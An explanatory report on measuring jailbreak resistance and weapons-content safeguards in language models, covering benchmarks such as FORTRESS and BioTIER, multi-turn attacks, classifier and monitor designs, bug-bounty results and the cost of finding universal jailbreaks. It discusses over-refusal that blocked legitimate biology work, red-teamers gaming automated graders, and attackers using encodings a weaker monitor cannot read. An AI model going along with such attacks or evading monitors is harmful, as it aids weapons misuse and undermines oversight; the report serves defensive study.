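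*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested the effect of repeating requests without a jailbreak. When the researchers sent a Llama 2 model each of 50 requests once, no grader counted any answer as a success. When they sent each request 100 times in the same words, the phrase list counted at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% of them and the language model for 50%. One researcher read the answers and put the figure at about 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing, at least for a small, old model like this one.

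The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. On another model, one attack had a success rate of 64% and a second had 32% when the first could generate up to 25 answers per request and the second only one. When both were limited to five answers, the first had a success rate of 16% and the second 66%. The new limit also changed how the first attack searched for prompts, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

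The formula assumes that tries are independent, but real ones are not, partly because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose half of a benchmark's requests have a 4% chance of success per try and the other half have none. The average is still 2%, but after 100 tries at each request, the attacker will have succeeded on only about 49% of them, not 87%, because repetition doesn't help with requests that have no chance of success.

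Attackers also learn from refusals, which can make later tries better than earlier ones, but they use up their best ideas early. In Franco's tests of an automated attack with three rounds, more than half of the successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came in the first round, compared with the roughly one third expected if every round had the same independent chance of success. On a hosted model, a developer that notices 50 suspicious requests may also close the account, which prevents further tries from it. The 87% figure is best read as a warning against trusting single tries, not as an estimate of any real attacker's chance of success.

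### FORTRESS and a commercial test on weapons requests

General benchmarks contain relatively little about national security, so Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data and tests, built one on that subject. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) includes 500 published prompts that experienced red-teamers wrote after probing leading models. Of these, 180 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and the rest cover terrorism, political violence, fraud and other crime.

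Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each prompt, and a panel of language models uses them to grade the answer. The questions are meant to determine whether the answer would help a criminal beyond what is easy to find elsewhere, which is a more demanding test than checking for a refusal.

Each prompt also has a harmless counterpart. For example, a prompt about repeating a famous robbery today is paired with one about the robbery's history. Without the harmless prompts, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. The table gives results for four of the 26 models that Knight and colleagues tested. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better.

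| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.1 | 21.8 |
| OpenAI o1 | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.1 | 0.06 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the safest of these models and also the most likely to refuse harmless requests. But o1 was nearly as safe with less than a quarter of the over-refusal score, so the tradeoff between safety and over-refusal is not fixed.

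These models are now well behind the frontier. The 500 prompts are public, so developers can train new models to refuse them. The benchmark also has only 37 chemical prompts and 30 biological ones. If a model fails on half of the 30 biological prompts, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way.

In October 2025, *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* reused the 180 weapons prompts and added 200 of its own, 50 each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All five authors work at Enkrypt AI, which sells security products for AI systems and stands to gain from alarming results. That is no reason to dismiss their figures, but the figures are hard to check because they did not release their full set of prompts.

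The study tested ten commercial models on each prompt in its plain form and with two kinds of attack. Its headline range of 2% to 96% runs from the best model's lowest rate to the worst model's highest, not between the two models' averages. Claude Opus 4's rate was between 2% and 28% depending on the attack, and Mistral Small's was between 89% and 96%.

On the company's own prompts, the median rate across the ten models was 33.8% for plain requests, 51.5% for disguised ones and 86.0% for a role-play attack. On the FORTRESS prompts, the rate for "plain" requests was 60.3%, and disguising them barely changed it, probably because red-teamers had already written those prompts as attacks.

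The role-play attack doubled the success rate even on the harmless counterparts of the FORTRESS prompts, which raises a doubt about the grading. The graders may have been too quick to call an answer unsafe, or the attack may have drawn harmful material out of innocent questions.

### The AI4I tests of three Claude models

The study by Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), is much larger and more recent. It first tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and a revision added Fable 5.1. The 7,826 requests fall into ten categories, from hate speech to child safety. An open-weight model without refusal training wrote the attacks, and no human expert took part.

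| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search, which rewrites the prompt after each failure | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| A single persuasive prompt | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both attacks together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encoding the text | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Attempts that got any reply at all | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

Fixed disguises have almost stopped working on the two models tested with them, each of which faced about 47,000 attempts. The three models differ most in how well they resist persuasion, and the newest did worst. Franco treats this as a step backwards from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. That may be right, but the model that wrote the attacks also changed between the two rounds, and Franco has not rerun Fable 5 against the newer attacker.

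The bottom row also complicates the comparison. Fable 5 often returned nothing, and an empty reply can't count as harmful. Among attempts that did get a reply, adaptive search succeeded at similar rates on all three models: 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against this attack comes largely from how often it declines to engage. Excluding empty replies is reasonable when studying how models respond to harmful requests, but it removes many of the cases in which a safeguard worked, and those cases matter when measuring whether attackers get help.

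Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. The tests produced 1,315 confirmed harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 620 from Fable 5, at little cost. However, the adaptive and persuasive attacks generate a new prompt for each request, so success on 8% of requests does not show that any single prompt works across requests. The study therefore provides little evidence about universal jailbreaks, which matter most for weapons.

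### Cisco's tests of longer conversations

Most benchmarks send one prompt and grade one answer. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared this method with attacks that continue over several turns. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), its May report, tested 15 hosted models with 2,006 single prompts each and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total.

Some models that looked safe on single prompts did much worse in conversation. The rate of successful attacks rose from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, from 2.2% to 11.2% for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. All three of Amazon's Nova models did better in conversation. Nova 2 Lite's rate fell from about 34% to 7.9%, the lowest of any model in the longer attacks. Extra turns should not make an attacker's job harder, so the two tests probably differ in more than length, for instance in what the attacker requests.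 The reasoning setting also mattered for Grok 4.1 Fast, which failed in 88.3% of the longer attacks with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on.

According to Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons out of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in July, within five turns, by steering the conversation gradually. According to the article's headline, success rates reached 88%. This matches the May figure for a different chatbot, Grok 4.1 Fast, across all kinds of content, so it is probably not a result about biology.

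The evidence shows only that skilled testers got something relevant from each of the three chatbots. It doesn't establish how often they succeeded, or whether the information was accurate or went beyond what a textbook contains.

### Mild and dangerous content side by side

Very few benchmarks report results for both offensive content and weapons. The table lists the closest comparisons from the studies above. Results can be compared only within a row, because the studies used different models, attacks and graders.

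| Test | Mild content | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|
| Franco, Opus 4.8 | 5.5% (insults, hate speech, bias) | 4.2% (physical safety) |
| Franco, Fable 5 | 4.4% (same) | 2.1% (same) |
| Franco, Fable 5.1 | 12.6% (same) | 8.1% (same) |
| Conley and Chang, single prompts | 27.5% (hate speech), 26.5% (profanity) | no chemical or biological rate given |
| *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* | not tested | 71.3% (chemical), 65.7% (biological) |

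Franco's rates combine adaptive search and persuasion. All three Claude models were easier to break on mild content than on physical safety, which fits Anthropic's priorities. But the physical safety category covers subjects such as self-harm, drugs and animal abuse, and none of the ten categories is specifically about chemical or biological weapons, so the results don't measure how well the models' biology safeguards work.

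Conley and Chang found that hate speech and profanity were the easiest content to extract with single prompts. This fits the same pattern, although Cisco chose many of the prompts because they were likely to succeed.

Chemical requests succeeded slightly more often than biological ones in *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*. With 50 prompts per domain, the gap is about three prompts, so it is weak evidence that chemistry safeguards are worse.

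The MLCommons benchmark covers both hate and weapons, but jailbreaks removed most of the difference between their results, so even this comparison depends on the attack.

### BioTIER

BioTIER, a benchmark from SecureBio, covers biology alone and uses no jailbreaks. It tests whether a model draws the line in the right place when an ordinary user asks directly. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts by 15 specialists with PhDs, who had to agree on every prompt over three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three tiers:

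- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 prompts) covers the narrow set of topics most relevant to a catastrophe, which models should refuse to discuss with general users.
- **Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern** (149 prompts) covers legitimate research that someone could misuse. Models should refuse these prompts from the general public but answer them for verified scientists.
- **Related Biology** (144 prompts) covers harmless biology, including questions that come close to a dangerous subject without being dangerous. Models should always answer these.

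The benchmark gives each model one score for refusing the 398 prompts in the upper two tiers and another for answering the 144 harmless ones. Each model received every prompt ten times. A block by the developer's filters counted as a refusal, and three language models voted on how to classify the remaining answers. A vague or generic reply also counted as a refusal, but a substantive answer with a warning did not.

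Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers and reran four of them on 2 July 2026. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused, first run | Hazardous prompts refused, 2 July | Harmless prompts answered, first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | not rerun | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86% to 89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95% to 98% |
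| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | about 98% or more |
| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | 47.1% | not rerun | about 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | about 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | not rerun | about 98% or more |

Even without a jailbreak, most models answered many of the questions that specialists thought they should refuse. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 in most of its ten runs. Protection also varied among models from the same company. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused only 41.1%, probably because Anthropic reserves its strongest protections for its most capable models.

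The most cautious models also refused the most harmless prompts, mainly those that came close to being hazardous. Such refusals hinder legitimate work. Constantin reports, for example, that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a disease outbreak. But Gemini 3.1 Pro became much stricter on hazardous prompts between the two runs, while its score on harmless ones changed by at most about two percentage points. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* takes this as evidence that a model can become safer without refusing harmless prompts more often.

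That conclusion seems right, but the harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than the hazardous ones, so a filter could separate some of them by style alone. Real scientists also ask long, practical questions, and a safeguard that does well on BioTIER might still block many of those questions.

Models with high average scores can also lack any defense on a particular theme. Most of the 52 models answered every question on one hazardous theme, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety. On that theme, the best-defended models were almost as open to an attacker as the worst. It accounted for 42% to 45% of the errors that each of the four best models made on hazardous prompts.

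The score also depends on SecureBio's view of what the public should be able to ask. *Beam Model Technical Report* points out that BioTIER measures refusal under one particular policy for general users. If a developer thinks the middle tier should be open to everyone, its model would get a low score for behaving as intended.

### Safeguards that change after release

Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks, with the same prompts and grading, and found that the results on hazardous prompts had shifted by 12 to 28 percentage points for three of them. Google seems to have added a filter in front of Gemini 3.1 Pro between the two runs. All of the refusals came from the model itself in the first run, but nearly all came from the filter in the second.

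SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (12 November 2026) describes two more changes. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of hazardous ones. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it has been reducing false alarms. Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later. Both changes came from the developers' filters, not the models themselves.

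A benchmark result for a hosted model therefore needs a date as well as a model name. The safeguards described in a developer's launch documents may have changed within weeks, for better or worse. Outsiders can track these changes by testing models regularly, which costs little compared with most safety research. These tests become less useful once developers train on the questions, so SecureBio withholds some of its prompts.

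### What the scores leave open

Benchmarks usually limit an attacker to a fixed number of prompts, often one and rarely more than a few dozen. Someone trying to build a weapon could spend weeks looking for a universal jailbreak. A model that resists 99% of automated attacks might give in to that person within days or never, and its benchmark score would be the same either way. FAR.AI tries to address this by measuring how much a successful attack costs. BioTIER leaves out jailbreaks, long conversations and languages other than English, so its scores measure how models respond to people who ask openly.

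A high success rate doesn't mean that the answers are correct. Quan and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between how often a model refused to design toxin-like proteins and how often screening software flagged its designs. GPT-5.2 refused 42.3% of the requests and DeepSeek-V3 refused none, yet about 24% of requests led to a flagged design in both cases. Ten models refused nothing, and their rates of flagged designs ranged from 0% to 24.4%, because some were too poor at biology to produce a plausible protein. Refusal did matter at the extreme, since the five models that refused more than 90% of requests all had rates of 1.1% or less. These results are computer predictions, and nobody made the proteins to test them. Counting harmful-looking answers also doesn't detect the jailbreak tax, which is the loss of accuracy that a jailbreak can cause.

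Marshall and colleagues describe BioTIER's results as an upper bound on the information people can get from a model, not as a measure of uplift. But the bound holds only for people who don't use a jailbreak. None of these benchmarks could measure uplift, because none has people try to use the answers.

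## Controlled tests of classifiers built for weapons content

Benchmarks compare finished products, so when one model scores better than another, it is hard to tell which safeguard made the difference. A controlled test runs the same attacks on one model with and without a safeguard. Anthropic has published detailed tests of this kind on classifiers it built to block only weapons content.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

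*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written list of rules, called a constitution, that divides subjects into harmful and harmless. The chemical-weapons version allows the model to explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. The list of harmless subjects is essential for limiting over-refusal because it shows the classifier where legitimate chemistry ends.

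Anthropic turns the rules into classifiers in four steps:

1. A model without refusal training writes questions on all the listed subjects, with harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise a subject in disguise.
3. A model invents new attacks to add to the collection, and contractors supply ordinary harmless text.
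4. Anthropic trains one classifier on the questions and another on the answers.

Nobody has to collect real examples of dangerous conversations. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain.

After each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The system can't take back what the user has already read, so it has to act before the dangerous part. The developer sets the threshold, and a lower one stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate users.

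### One model with and without the classifiers

Sharma and colleagues guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with chemical-weapons classifiers and attacked it with thousands of automatically generated jailbreaks, including kinds absent from the classifiers' training data. They then ran the same attacks on the model without the classifiers. Anthropic reports the exact success rate in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post with the same title as the paper.

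| | Model alone | Model with classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 86% | 4.4% |
| Added refusals of ordinary traffic | none | 0.38 percentage points |
| Added computing cost | none | 23.7% |

The 86% success rate is high partly because the researchers excluded every attack that failed on a model with no refusal training. Of the remaining attacks, refusal training stopped about one in seven, and the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest. The classifiers added about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but this is a rough estimate and the difference is not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

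A second comparison used a sample of attacks written by people. A model with no safeguards gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and refusal training lowered this only to 14%. An input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low probably because the attackers, trying to get past the classifiers, had changed their questions so much that even an unprotected model no longer gave the harmful answer.

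### What paid attackers managed

The human attacks came from an earlier test of a prototype, which covered all four kinds of CBRN weapon. Anthropic invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a possible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. They submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, the most successful participant got answers to six questions, and only by combining several jailbreaks.

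However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The thousands of hours of resistance to jailbreaks and the 0.38-point rise in refusals therefore come from different systems, and it would be a mistake to quote them as results for a single system.

Grading was a weak point in this test too. The most successful reports mostly exploited the automated grader, for instance with very long answers that mentioned many of the expected points. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. However, Anthropic paid participants as soon as they reached half the detail, so they had little reason to look for better answers.

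In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to jailbreak a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants (one of them a team) did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another borderline, and paid out $55,000.

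A similar amount of effort had found no universal jailbreak against the prototype. The public participants had some advantages over a real attacker, although they had to stop after seven days and an attacker would not. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally investigate accounts that kept triggering them.

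Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Partial success was common in the public challenge, where Anthropic's chart shows that all 339 participants passed the first question and four passed the eighth. His objection is strongest for projects held up by one hard step, where a low number of universal jailbreaks could be falsely reassuring because an answer to one question might be enough.

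### The second version

Further testing revealed attacks that the first version missed because it screened questions and answers separately, and each looked harmless by itself. These attacks also made the model less capable, an effect known as the jailbreak tax. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. This difference worried Anthropic's researchers because it suggested that someone could find an attack that reduced accuracy even less.

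The first of three changes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) was to replace the separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the question that prompted it. This worked better but used 50% more compute. The second change was to put a classifier that uses less compute in front, so that the exchange classifier had to examine only about a tenth of traffic. The first-stage classifier can flag exchanges on weaker evidence because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

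Third, they replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, which reuses numbers that the model has already computed while writing its answer. The probe multiplies each number by a weight it learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. Averaging the score over neighbouring tokens keeps one odd word from setting it off. This costs almost nothing, and the probe tends to make different mistakes from a separate classifier. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which bases its decision on both scores:

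final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Red-teamers attacked each design with eight CBRN questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as a high-risk flaw if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Computing cost relative to first version |
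|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The cost fell sharply, and Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, but that compares 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper. Compared with the first version in this table, the drop is about a third.

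The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than it appears in the table, because it rests on the discovery of a single flaw. If the system had been no better than the first version, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The designs also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards as testing went on.

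Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions. They had found four on the first version, after an average of 27 hours each. They also found none on the two-classifier system, but experts working outside the bounty programme later broke it with universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system probably has universal jailbreaks too, so it is more useful to ask how much skill and time they take to find than whether they exist.

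### OpenAI's layers, tested one at a time

OpenAI's July 2025 safeguards for ChatGPT agent divided biological content into three levels. The model had to refuse any help with weaponization. It could discuss high-risk dual-use work, such as modifying or growing a self-replicating agent, only in general terms. General scientific explanations were allowed. OpenAI backed up the model with a topic filter followed by a reasoning monitor.

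| Layer | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Prompts by red-teamers with relevant PhDs | 87.9% of responses safe |
| Refusal training | Risky prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% of responses safe |
| Topic filter | Sample representing real traffic | Caught 96.0% of biology; 73.7% of flags correct |
| Reasoning monitor | Hard cases, including past jailbreaks | Caught 83.8% of forbidden content; 64.7% of flags correct |

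The layers could be effective together even though none is impressive alone. If they failed independently and these rates applied to the same prompts, the model would give an unsafe response to 12.1% of the experts' prompts, and the two filters together would catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, of those. Only about 2.4% of the prompts would then get an unsafe answer past every layer. The real figure for a skilled attacker is likely to be higher, because a disguise that gets past one layer is more likely than average to get past the next.

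In four rounds of outside testing, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that got through the safeguards. Its testers could see the monitor's private reasoning, which an ordinary attacker could not. OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, another outside tester, spent 40 hours and found three attacks that beat some layers but not all. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

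OpenAI also used the red-teamers to test its account monitoring. It sent two days of their traffic through the normal review process, which identified every active red-teamer, and staff banned the accounts. This is encouraging, though people who attack a system all day are easier to notice than someone who asks one careful question a week.

In September 2026 OpenAI added a safeguard to GPT-6 Astra by training it to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users whom the company's systems have flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI also tested the model on jailbreaks generated by attacker models that were not used in its training, and found that its refusal rates stayed high.

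### Why the two kinds of failure can come apart

ChatGPT agent's refusal training was not obviously better at biology than at abuse. On OpenAI's difficult test conversations, the model responded safely to 80.3% of those involving threatening harassment and 89.1% of those involving threatening hate, compared with 87.9% of the PhD red-teamers' biology prompts. The tests differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. But an unsafe biology answer also had to get past two filters that were not meant to stop threats or slurs, so getting the system to write abuse would be evidence about its refusal training but not about those filters.

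The Claude experiment separates the two even more clearly. Adding the classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% without changing the underlying model. A jailbreak that could make the model write an insult should still work, because the classifiers' rules cover only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues did not test insults, so this is an inference from the classifiers' design.

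Classifiers built for weapons content are the main reason to doubt that hosted models that fail on mild content will also fail on dangerous content. Developers could build similar filters for offensive content, but whether something is offensive depends on context, and offensive language also appears in fiction, history, jokes and news reports. A strict filter would therefore probably block far more legitimate writing than a weapons filter does.

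Narrow classifiers also leave some dangerous subjects uncovered. Anthropic launched biology-only classifiers in May 2025, although its researchers had already built chemical ones. ChatGPT agent's topic filter screened only for biology, so a purely chemical question might never have reached the second check, even though the model's High rating also covered chemistry.

### The price in blocked questions

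Claude Fable 5 shows how much a cautious filter can hinder legitimate users. At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would frustrate some users. The alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while the company refined its biology classifier. The earlier release benefited everyone who wanted the model for other work, but it left biologists with an overly strict filter.

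Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that users complained that harmless requests set off the filter and that sessions stopped in the middle of a task, and the blocking became a running joke.

The August 2026 update that cut these blocks by about 85% mostly changed the rules. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, test results and schoolwork now mostly get through. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. The update shows that much of the original blocking was unnecessary, but the announcement includes no before-and-after figures for jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the looser filter is any easier to bypass.

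Most of the people blocked by even a much better classifier would be innocent, because hardly anyone is trying to build a weapon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people ask a model about biology in a month and ten of them want a weapon. The classifier blocks nine of the ten, and it also blocks 1% of everyone else. The table shows what happens as the developer lowers that 1% rate.

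| Innocent users blocked | Number of innocent people blocked | Attackers blocked | Chance that a blocked user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.15% (an 85% cut) | 1,500 | 9 | 0.6% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 9 | 1.8% |

In the first row, the filter blocks more than 1,100 innocent people for every attacker. Cutting wrongful blocks by 85% spares 8,500 people, but more than 99% of those still blocked are innocent. For half of the blocked users to be attackers, the filter could wrongly block only about one in 111,000 innocent people.

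A single block is therefore very weak evidence against the person blocked, and passing the question to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, is a more proportionate response than closing the account. The filter is still useful because it stops nine attackers out of ten.

Repeated blocks of the same user are not independent, so they are weaker evidence than they would be if they were. With the numbers in the first row, each independent block would multiply the odds that someone is an attacker by 90 (0.9/0.01). One block would raise the probability from 0.001% to 0.09%, two to about 7.5%, and three to about 88%. But a virologist asks about viruses every day and might be blocked every day, so a developer that banned people after three blocks would ban many virologists.

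### Verified access for researchers

Some of these blocks aren't mistakes by the classifier at all. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker type the same question, no analysis of the text can tell them apart. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes to settle such cases by checking who is asking. The system would work like this:

1. Experts divide a field into categories of knowledge by risk.
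2. The developer decides what proof each category requires. Basic biology might need none, common laboratory protocols an identity check, and the riskiest topics an official biosafety certificate.
3. A classifier works out which category an answer falls into.
4. If the user lacks the right proof, the system refuses and explains how to get it, or in doubtful cases answers but keeps a closer watch.

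If users had to verify their identity, an attacker would need credentials as well as a jailbreak prompt. Identity checks cost less than $2 per person, and Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required them for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

The case for verifying users is strongest for questions that models already refuse, since verified researchers would gain access and no one else would lose any. Extending verification to questions that models now answer freely is harder to justify, because every legitimate user would have to prove who they are to keep the access they already have.

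OpenAI and Anthropic already offer versions of this idea in their exemptions for vetted organisations. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, for instance, gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

The title of Wybitul's paper overstates what the proposal can do. Wybitul sets out a framework without testing it and acknowledges several difficulties. Linking real names to sensitive questions creates a record that someone could leak or use for surveillance. Many countries have no equivalent of the certificates the system would require, so it could shut out competent researchers there unless developers approved them by hand. The classifier would still make errors, and some dangerous knowledge may be impossible to separate from the knowledge that ordinary research needs.

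Verifying someone's identity also doesn't establish what they intend. A trained scientist with a valid certificate may be more dangerous than a novice, and an outsider could steal or borrow a scientist's account. OpenAI accepts that its safety then depends partly on the security of the organisations it admits, which is one reason to keep monitoring verified users and refusing to help them with weaponization.

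## How much time and money it takes to break a model

Skilled testers can eventually break nearly every model, so the effort they need is a better measure of a model's safeguards than whether they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute has measured that effort in hours of expert work, and FAR.AI in dollars.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives four comparisons of how long the institute's red-teamers took to find a universal jailbreak, but does not name the models.

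| Comparison | Easier target | Harder target |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading models, six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (other misuse) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended hosted one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

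In the first row, the newer model took about 40 times as much effort to break. The red-teamers broke the older model using a publicly known weakness, and their attack worked on 98% of requests. For the newer model they had to invent a complex attack, which worked on 89%. Part of the difference in effort therefore comes from what the red-teamers already knew when they started. Other attackers can also use a publicly known weakness, at least until the developer fixes it.

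The 40-fold increase comes from one pair of models, so it does not establish a general rate of progress. The institute says that progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse are compared. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The time needed also depends on the attacker, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its own specialists to develop a similar attack.

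In the third row, breaking the model's safeguards on biology took as long as it did for the better-defended model in the comparison between developers. Davies connects the gap in this row to the familiar pattern in which a company publishes strong safety results for a new model and people soon post its toxic outputs on social media. However, the institute describes the other requests only as non-biological misuse, so they may have been for something more serious than insults.

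Five hours of expert time is still little enough that a well-funded group could pay for it many times over, though a lone novice might never manage the same attack. Safeguards can also cover a protected category unevenly. The institute found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

### Whether more capable models are harder to break

More capable models tended to be slightly more robust in a public contest in which people attacked AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute compared each model's resistance in the contest with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The R² was 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31), so differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness.

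The contest covered a range of malicious requests, not biology in particular, and GPQA is only one measure of capability. But a link this weak could hardly explain a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. Davies attributes such gains to targeted work by the companies instead.

Wei and colleagues found that greater model capability can even help the attacker. If a model can process a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring system can't, the attacker can use it to exchange messages with the model that the monitor can't read.

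The institute's researchers have since automated attacks on the strongest classifiers, so hours of human effort may now be a less useful measure. Most newer public results are success rates or dollar costs.

### How FAR.AI tested 1,500 attacks

Timm and colleagues compiled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half have an openly stated harmful purpose. The other half are requests for technical content so specific that it should have little legitimate use, and two outside experts rated each request in this half. The experts agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where many materials and procedures also have ordinary uses.

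The attacks came from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer then put together another 500 from the building blocks that tend to work in practice, without tailoring the combinations to any model or domain.

Trying all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests would have taken 2.16 million requests for four models, so Timm and colleagues tested them in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

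1. Each attack faces eight requests in the domain and must succeed on at least four.
2. An attack that passes faces 24 new requests and must succeed on at least 12.
3. An attack that passes again faces all 72 requests. If it succeeds on at least 75% of them, which means 54, it counts as universal in that domain.

The first stage took about 240,000 requests. It rarely discards a good attack by chance, since an attack with a true success rate of 75% has about a 3% chance of failing on more than half of eight requests.

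A language model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained at least half of the harmful content on a prepared list.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Headline cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
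| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

By these counts, an attacker picking combinations at random would try about 16 on Grok 4.5 and about 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro before finding a universal jailbreak. Someone with the red-teamer's experience would need to try only one or two on Grok and two or three on Gemini.

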